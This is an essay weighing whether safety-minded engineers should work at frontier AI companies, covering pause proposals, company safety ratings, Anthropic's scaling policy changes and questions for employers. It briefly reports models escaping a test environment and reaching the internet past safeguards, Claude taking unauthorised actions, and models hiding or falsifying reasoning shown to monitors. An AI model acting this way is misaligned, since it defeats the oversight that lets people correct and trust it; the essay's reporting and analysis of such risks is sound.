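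On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a public share offering only days earlier. Describing a product as powerful enough to be dangerous may also advertise it.

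Carlsmith thinks Anthropic has a limited supply of credibility for such warnings and should use it wisely. The warnings are credible partly because they can hurt the company. Later in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks. A company that only wanted publicity would not choose this result, although Anthropic may not have expected it.

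Outsiders can discover some dangers themselves. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's models, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests. Warnings can also do harm. Ellen argues that research into what AI might be able to do gives others at the same company ideas about what to build. The Mythos announcement could have had this effect on rivals, though there is no evidence that it did.

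### Would a slowdown now cause a faster jump later?

A new model's abilities depend on its training methods and computing power. Suppose companies stopped training larger models for three years while the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year. When they resumed, they would have eight times as much computing power and could make three years' progress in one step. Society would lose the chance to study the models in between, which might have been similar to the dangerous ones without being dangerous themselves. 80,000 Hours counts this problem, known as a hardware overhang, among the reasons slower progress might not always be safer. OpenAI has used a related argument to defend developing and releasing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours thinks that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures casts doubt on his sincerity, but that the argument could still be right.

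Ellen doubts that the stock of chips would keep growing during a pause. Manufacturers expand because of demand from AI companies, which were buying chips faster than Nvidia, the main supplier, could make them. Spending in 2026 supports this argument. Axios describes AI data centre construction as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and few investors would keep funding it at this rate if their customers had stopped training larger models. Companies would still buy some chips to run their existing models, so the overhang would be smaller than in the example but probably not zero.

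The argument also applies mainly to a pause that everyone joins. If one company slows down alone, its rivals use the new chips as they arrive, and no unused stock builds up. An international agreement could limit chips as well as training. A company that speeds up today also gives manufacturers a reason to produce more chips, which adds to any later jump. A possible overhang is therefore a weak reason to help a frontier company go faster, though it is a reason to design a pause carefully.

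### The case for joining Anthropic

Anthropic publicly argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be at the frontier. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described this reasoning more critically. In his view, staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Pachocki says OpenAI decided to seek far more computing power than it had planned because it believed it could influence the effects of very powerful AI only from the frontier.

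Carlsmith's essay is a more careful defence, partly because he concedes so much. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction or play an important part in it. He believes nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem under great time pressure, even though those systems may be unreliable or working against their overseers. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk, and that the only acceptable reason to try to build it is that somebody else might do so anyway.

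He still judges Anthropic to be net positive in expectation, because he thinks the good it can do outweighs its marginal contribution to the race and to risky development. A frontier company is unusually well placed to share alignment research on its strongest models, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour, support good regulation and pauses, and turn its models to safety research at the right moment. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. But he is "less sure than I'd like to be", and he distrusts any version of the argument that requires Anthropic to accept crippling commercial losses.

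Carlsmith also considered the view that people worried about AI should focus on restraining its development from outside the companies. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that much of its value comes from giving researchers time to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He adds that a company can make restraint more likely in several ways, such as by credibly sharing evidence of danger. His later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, examines restraint in more detail and treats it as one of three things that safe development requires.

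Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic is net positive. As in the example of the researcher and the sales manager, an employee's own work can do enough good to outweigh the harm of strengthening her employer. He knows safety researchers at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to work there.

Carlsmith's case is weakest on how Anthropic would act under pressure. He thinks a time may come when it should leave the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. If it stayed, much of the good he hopes for would be missing when it was most needed.

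### The case against

Joe Rogero, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote an essay that answers every engineer's question about frontier companies with "No". He supports many kinds of alignment research and thinks that many would advance capabilities very little, but he objects to doing it at a company whose main product is faster progress. He argues that most safety work there either feeds into the next model or gives the company an excuse to build it, while the hard problems remain unsolved. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, but thinks it is too little and too late.

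Rogero judges companies by whether they would notice that their safety efforts were failing and stop scaling until they understood more. He believes every major company fails this test. He thinks Anthropic couldn't hold off training its next model for long, even if its own researchers advised against it, because it depends on investors. Employees who hope to change this from inside would have to gain influence in an organisation committed to speed, keep their judgement, push against its financial interests and survive the backlash. He thinks people have already tried this at OpenAI and failed.

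He also doubts that insiders could raise the alarm at a critical moment. Companies are likely to restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff. Someone who speaks out can usually do it only once, because the company will then move her away from sensitive work. And there may be no single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders, so she might wait too long for one.

Ellen's post is aimed specifically at technical safety researchers, and he gives four reasons why their work inside these companies does harm:

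1. **They can't keep up.** Other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more outside systems. Ellen thinks safety researchers will never find general methods that contain all the resulting interactions.
2. **Their results make AI more powerful.** Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them.
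3. **Competition changes their jobs.** Managers under commercial pressure can tell a researcher to do work she never signed up for, and she must either comply or lose her job. Long hours among people with the same pay and employer also make it harder to think clearly about safety.
4. **They make the company look good.** A visible safety team helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

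80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that even some non-safety roles could be the best next step for some of its readers. Ellen answered that such roles let some people gain skills and contacts, but also help the companies to scale commercially. When someone else asked why it would be worse for safety-minded people to fill these jobs, he replied that it can be limiting to treat the choice as purely individual. He argued that if organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending the jobs and said why, a whole community could withdraw its endorsement from the companies, which one person declining an offer can't do. He would rather see less talented people, who looked less trustworthy, take the jobs. The formula for a single job is incomplete because it leaves out what an employee's presence signals to others. But a boycott withdraws a community's endorsement only if many people join it, and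 one applicant can't control whether they do.

A reader of Ellen's post objected that if people who worry about safety stay away, the companies will be staffed by people who don't. The reader argued that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive colleagues could change what everyone there assumes. The reader even favoured taking capabilities jobs, because managers find it easier to dismiss a warning from the safety team than from an engineer. Ellen replied that he knew of no researcher who had decided to blow the whistle on their company.

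Events in 2026 have answered part of this exchange. Safety staff can evidently criticise their employer in public and keep their jobs, at least for now. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two colleagues who were staying publicly confirmed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees are the most concerned, and that researchers can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". It is harder to tell whether such criticism changes what the company builds, and Coxon seems to have thought that resigning would do more.

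Another argument for joining is that even a tiny increase in the chance of safe superintelligence could be very valuable. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of building the first superintelligence safely, and one researcher raises it to 20.01%. That increase is worth 100 units, ten times what the safety researcher achieved in the earlier example. Rogero doubts that one more researcher could raise the odds noticeably. Even if she could, her work might also speed up the company and leave everyone else less time. If this lowered the world's chances by the same 0.01 percentage points in other ways, her net effect would be zero.

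### Can governments slow AI down?

Much of Rogero's case depends on what else a talented person could do. He considers policy and technical governance the most urgent and neglected work, and thinks it is a mistake to dismiss a worldwide halt as impossible. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* similarly argues that slowing AI to good effect looks difficult, but so does designing safe versions of potentially world-conquering machines before anyone builds dangerous ones, and people take on that task enthusiastically.

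In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo describes a more detailed proposal, "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The slowdown would be mild by most standards, since the economy would still roughly double every year.

The restrictions of summer 2026 show that a government can act against a leading company within days, but they only limited who could use particular models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to stop training new ones, and the restrictions did not apply to Chinese developers. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe that the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't exist yet. Someone who thinks governments could build those tools in time has a strong reason to work on them, probably outside a frontier company, while someone who thinks they couldn't has more reason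 to make the leading companies as careful as possible.

### The main cruxes

The table lists eight questions on which the two sides disagree and the evidence that would change a reasonable person's mind about each. "Favours joining" means that the answer makes it more likely that helping the company does good.

| Question | Answer that favours joining | Who holds which view | What would move it |
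|---|---|---|---|
| Would others build equally powerful AI almost as soon? | Yes | Carlsmith thinks only this could justify building superintelligence; Rogero thinks the companies' research hastens it | How long rivals take to match an advance that one company keeps secret |
| Does useful safety research need the strongest models? | Yes | 80,000 Hours says access often makes the work better; Rogero thinks able researchers can do good work elsewhere | Whether methods from small models keep failing on large ones |
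| Does safety research inside a company reduce risk more than it speeds up AI? | Yes | 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research does; Ellen thinks it does net harm | Whether the results mainly improve products or also lead companies to delay them |
| Do rivals copy good practice? | Yes, even when it is expensive | 80,000 Hours sees influence on written policies; *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* predicts that reckless companies won't follow | A rival adopting a safeguard that loses it sales |
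| Would the company spend a lead on safety? | Yes | Carlsmith hopes so but isn't confident; Rogero says no | A leading company delaying a major training run for months while rivals catch up |
| Do warnings from builders achieve more than warnings from outsiders? | Yes | Carlsmith thinks builders are unusually credible; critics suspect marketing | Governments acting as quickly on outside evidence as they did on Mythos |
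| Can governments impose a slowdown in time? | No, or only with the companies' help | Rogero and Kokotajlo think it is worth pursuing; Carlsmith supports it but wouldn't rely on it alone | A verified agreement between the US and China that limits training |
| Can researchers solve alignment while companies keep scaling? | Yes | Pachocki thinks so only with slowdowns; Ellen thinks the task is intractable | Whether alignment and monitoring improve or weaken in each new generation of models |

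If rivals would build the same systems just as soon, a company does little harm by speeding up, but holding back wouldn't delay those systems much either. Someone who excuses the company's speed on these grounds can't also give it full credit for every delay. The company's value would then depend mostly on its research, standards and warnings.

If alignment turns out to be easy, frontier companies are less dangerous than their critics believe, but an additional safety researcher also achieves less. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers who have become much more optimistic. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative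 work. An additional safety researcher achieves most if alignment is hard enough to need her work but can still be solved in the time available.

On the evidence of 2026, rivals are probably close enough behind that no single company controls the pace, and some safety research needs the strongest models. Both points favour joining a safety team. The case for sales or capabilities work depends heavily on the company being willing to give up a lead for safety, and the evidence for that is much weaker. An applicant can investigate this herself, because companies have made written promises about when they will stop, and some of those promises have already come due.

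## What a company's promises and conduct reveal

The engineer can't see how a frontier company would behave if safety became very expensive, but she can study what it has already said and done. Suppose she starts with a 50% estimate that the company is serious, meaning it would give up part of its lead to avoid a catastrophe. She reads its mission statement, which promises safe AI. If every serious company would publish such a statement, and 95% of the others would too, the statement should raise her estimate only from 50% to 51%.

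Then the engineer learns that the company cancelled a profitable product because its own tests showed danger. If 60% of serious companies would have done this and only 10% of the others, her estimate that the company is serious should rise from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a costly signal, an action that would be expensive for a company that did not mean what it says, is stronger evidence than words. The economist Michael Spence used similar reasoning in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Employers can infer something about ability from a degree if less able people find it harder to get one. The engineer learns much less from a loss that a regulator or an accident forced on the company, because a company that wasn't serious would have suffered it too.

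### From mission statements to costly decisions

Mission statements and speeches are the weakest evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for what companies do.

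A published policy is somewhat better because outsiders can compare it with the company's later conduct. The comparison works best when the policy contains a number or a date, but the institute's reviewers found that the thresholds in safety frameworks are rarely quantitative. A company can then argue that its model hasn't crossed a threshold, or rewrite the policy before it does. Independent ratings spare an applicant from reading all these policies, but they are based largely on the same documents.

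Governance documents show who has the final say when safety and profit conflict. The reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. Formal power can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

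The strongest evidence is a decision that made the company lose something it wanted. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, which is good evidence that it will sometimes give up revenue for a principle. But the dispute was over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so the refusal is weaker evidence about how the company would treat a dangerous training run.

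### How the ratings work

The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the domains they knew about. They decided how much each indicator counted within a domain, and the overall grade is the unweighted average of the six domain grades. The table gives the results for five of the companies. Of the other four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

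| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

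Because the domains count equally, a company can raise its overall grade as much by publishing more information as by making a better plan for controlling very powerful AI. Someone worried about extinction should therefore look first at the existential safety domain, where no company did better than a D+. The top three companies differ too little in that domain to settle a choice between them.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights. It also thinks its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which an applicant could learn more about by talking to staff.

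SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks, so a company that wrote an excellent framework and then ignored it could still score well. Its criteria cover whether a company looks for risks systematically, turns them into measurable thresholds, plans safeguards for each, and makes particular people responsible. Each criterion has a fixed weight in the final percentage score. In July 2025, TIME reported scores of 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores may be out of date.

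AI Lab Watch was a broader scorecard run by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. He listed actions companies should take to prevent a catastrophe, grouped them into categories, weighted both by importance and scored the companies on public information. Most companies got 0% on preparing to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect the 2026 events described below. When the site was new, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. The list of actions is still a useful source of questions.

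Nobody seems to have shown that any of these ratings predicts how companies behave. This would be hard to show because there are few companies and they rarely face an expensive choice in public. Two events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that the ratings do. Anthropic came first in the institute's winter 2025 edition, then dropped its pledge to pause in February. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in July, the same month it revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. The ratings are probably more useful for identifying companies that do almost nothing about safety than for choosing between the leaders.

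### OpenAI's computing power and exit agreements

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. The promise was more specific than most but still ambiguous, because the company was buying computing power quickly. If its total doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years.

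The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received anything close to the 20%.

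A comment on the forum post *Introducing AI Lab Watch* offers some evidence on the other side, describing complaints from OpenAI employees outside the team that it had too much computing power. This is hearsay, but both accounts could be true if the team got more than its colleagues thought fair and far less than the company had promised. The number made the promise look verifiable, but outsiders couldn't check it because OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its computing power.

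Also in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from the agreements.

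Before then, an applicant might reasonably have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had few complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, so his criticism of OpenAI was also a costly signal. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked it down for this in 2026.

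### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used if-then rules. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

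Version 3, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. It has one list of what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and another of what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The first includes existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, while security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only on the second. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report assessing the overall danger from its models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it will publicly grade itself on.

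Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were so slow that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards without help from national security agencies. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

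Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, disliked the change at first and then became more positive. They point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. From the second version onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger an expensive pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they would rather the company be honest about this than make a commitment it wouldn't keep.

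They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible alarm, given how much Anthropic would have had to give up. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on would not have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. It could, for example, have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals at fairly low cost.

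Version 3 also raised the threshold for AI that does AI research, the ability most relevant to loss of control, and weakened what Anthropic must do when a model reaches it. Previously, the next threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. If a model reaches the new threshold, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which are not binding.

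The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, but he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that it was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's piece said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account.

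That complaint should worry an applicant more than the footnote. The employees were probably sincere, and an applicant who asked them about the policy would have come away with a false belief. She should read the policy herself, including the clauses on exceptions and amendments, and check that she has the current version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

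According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed commitments to pause. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but that change can't explain all of these reversals, since OpenAI had already added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025. A written promise to pause is therefore weak evidence about any of these companies, because the company can withdraw it just when it becomes hard to keep.

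### Anthropic's measures in late 2026

For a few weeks in the summer, OpenAI looked more cautious than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic had paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet.

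These pauses all followed an incident or a specific danger, so they show how the companies behave once something has gone wrong. By contrast, on November 30 Anthropic announced a delay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as voluntary. The company moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the purpose was to meet "a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's summary of TechCrunch's reporting (*Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January*, 2026).

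Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Two weeks is short, but the rule restricts the company's internal use of a model, which most release policies don't.

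Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would be giving up half of it. But smaller research projects continued, so the delay did not set back all of the company's work by six weeks. Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

The share price matters because an announcement is evidence of seriousness only if companies that aren't serious are less likely to make it. Suppose investors like such announcements, so that 40% of companies that aren't serious would make one, instead of the 10% assumed earlier. The engineer's estimate should then rise to 60% rather than 86%. The shares may have risen for other reasons, and a higher price doesn't recover lost training time. Anthropic also had its reputation to protect, since it had joined the stock market eleven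 days earlier, the day after a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it unsafe. The delay is still evidence of seriousness, but weaker evidence than the number of weeks lost suggests.

The outside evaluators may be a better sign. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators placed inside the company, after committing in the autumn to give them access similar to an employee's. METR had already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff there. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this finding even though it was awkward for a company calling for the industry to slow down. An evaluator who can publish bad news makes it harder for the company to break its promises later.

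Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice. He also thinks its best practices are still badly inadequate, so raising rivals to its level doesn't justify speeding up the race. The November measures don't resolve that objection.

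January will provide a better test. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. If training starts on schedule and Anthropic publishes nothing about what improved, the delay will look more like a planned gap between projects. If he extends it while rivals catch up, that would be the strongest evidence so far that a leading company will give up some of its lead for safety.

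### Doubts about unreleased models

Six days before the delay, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how severe the risks were.

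OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson also mentioned the delay to pre-training, so Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared.

Two dozen unnamed people can't show what thousands of employees think, especially since worried staff are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the account fits what Evan Hubinger and Jakub Pachocki have said under their own names about alignment and hidden reasoning. An applicant can be fairly confident that the concern is real and that some senior people share it, but less confident about how common it is.

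Given the report, she should also ask how the company uses its models internally, as well as whether it releases them. Holding a model back costs the company sales, which is a sign of restraint. But if staff use the model to write code and run experiments, it still speeds up the next one, and it may be dangerous inside the company too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing took place only after a period of broad internal use.

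### Ten questions for an employer or its former staff

Asking a manager, a current team member and a former employee the same questions helps, because differences between their answers may be more informative than any one answer. The former employee may be freer to speak, but the engineer should ask about exit agreements first, because the answer affects how she interprets everything else.

Even applicants who turn down an offer can have some influence on the company. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may name a practice only to fit in, but a short, honest email takes the applicant almost no effort.

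| Question | What a good answer would show | What a bad answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| What did you sign, or will I have to sign, on leaving? | The employer shares the contract before she accepts, and it allows criticism: former staff can speak freely | She can see it only after joining, or her shares depend on it: silence from former staff means little |
| What has the organisation given up for safety in the past year? | A dated decision with a known cost: safety has won at least one real conflict | Only losses that a regulator or an accident forced on it: its willingness is untested |
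| Who can stop a training run or a release, and has anyone done it? | A named person or body has used the power against the executives' wishes: the power is real | Executives can overrule everyone: safety depends on their judgement |
| Which result would make you stop training? | A measurable result, decided in advance: staff could notice a broken promise | "We would know it if we saw it", or it depends on rivals: the company can always continue |
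| Which safety promises have you weakened, and why? | A frank list with reasons: staff know the policy and can discuss its faults | A denial that the published versions contradict: staff are uninformed or evasive |
| How much computing power does this team get, and who settles disputes? | A figure that team members confirm: the team can do its work | A share of an unknown total, or former members who remember refusals: the promise may be empty |
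| What can outside evaluators see, and can they publish without your approval? | Access similar to an employee's, and published criticism: outsiders can check the company's claims | Access only to finished models, or a company veto: the evaluation is partly publicity |
| What must a model pass before staff use it widely? | Tests before internal use: the company takes loss of control seriously | Tests only before public release: the most dangerous period may go unchecked |
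| What happened the last time someone here raised a serious concern? | A changed plan, and the person still has influence: objecting can work | Nobody can think of a case, or the person was sidelined: objecting is risky or pointless |
| Where have people in this role moved when priorities changed? | Most stayed in safety work, and some refused a transfer: the job is likely to remain what she accepted | Most moved to product teams: she should value the job as capabilities work |

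## Why an organisation's effect is hard to know, even for a safety nonprofit

The engineer could get honest answers to all ten questions from both employers and still not know whether either makes a catastrophe less likely, because she would learn how each organisation behaves but not what effect that has. The evaluator's effect is hard to judge too, even though it builds no frontier models and so lacks the most obvious way of doing harm. People who have spent years in AI safety disagree about whether particular nonprofits, grants and research projects have helped at all.

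### Why more facts may not settle it

A catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once, so nobody can measure an organisation's effect on it by comparing many cases, as medical researchers do when they give a drug to a thousand patients and a placebo to another thousand. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an organisation cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and a 50% chance that it changes nothing. If no catastrophe happens, her estimate that the organisation helped should rise from 50% to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.90), or 50.3%. The outcome would be almost no evidence that the organisation helped, even though a cut of one percentage point would be a thousand times what the safety researcher's own output achieved in the earlier example.

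Benefits and harms also depend on how other people react. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gives examples in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. Even research that sounds plainly good, such as work on detecting whether an AI system is scheming against its developers, might do harm. It might excite other researchers so much that they drop another approach that would have worked. It might succeed well enough to convince people they have solved the problem when they haven't. Or it might give a small group enough control over its AI to seize power.

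An organisation's work can reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it does more good than harm. If a law reduced the number of companies building frontier AI from ten to three, regulators could watch them more closely and would be more likely to prevent a loss of control. But the three remaining companies, or a government that controlled them, would have more power over everyone else. Whether someone welcomes the law will depend on whether they mainly fear rogue AI or tyranny, and better data on its effects may not resolve the disagreement.

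Secrecy makes an organisation's effect harder to know, and it isn't limited to frontier companies. In 2022 Conjecture, a London alignment company, adopted a policy of keeping projects separate so that dangerous ideas wouldn't spread. Only its chief executive could see all the projects. An employee might have judged her own project correctly without knowing about the one that mattered most.

Organisations also change after people join them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to distribute the benefits of AI widely, and within four years it created a for-profit company to raise money. Someone who joined in 2017 could have judged her employer correctly at the time and still been wrong about what her work would eventually support.

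### Hidden failure

A startup that sells something nobody wants runs out of money. A safety project can carry on for years without making anyone safer, because its users and funders can't easily tell. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* calls this "hidden failure" and explains it with a simple equation:

Impact = adoption × effectiveness

A project can easily count its users, citations and grants, but its effectiveness is much harder to measure. It may address a problem that has little to do with catastrophe, offer a solution that doesn't work, or carry out a good idea badly. A project's effect is its adoption multiplied by its effectiveness, so wider adoption makes a harmful project worse. If twenty companies adopt an evaluator's test and each adoption lowers the risk by one unit (one in a million), the test lowers it by 20 units. But if the test misses the behaviour that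 matters and companies become less careful once their models pass, the same twenty adoptions could add 20 units, and the evaluator's annual report would look the same.

An early project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, shows that safety research can be praised without achieving its goal. Its researchers wanted a language model that would never continue a story by having someone get injured, as practice for preventing rarer and worse failures. They used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training it on them. They fell well short, and could still find failures by sampling the model's output at random. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper anyway. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, recalled that the reviewers' favourite part seemed to be a feature Redwood had included somewhat arbitrarily.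 Redwood recognised that it had missed its target and said so, but someone who judged it by its list of publications would have counted the project as a success.

### The critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics with experience in alignment research published long assessments of Redwood and Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. The Redwood assessment appeared in the spring and the Conjecture one in June. The critics showed each organisation a draft before publishing.

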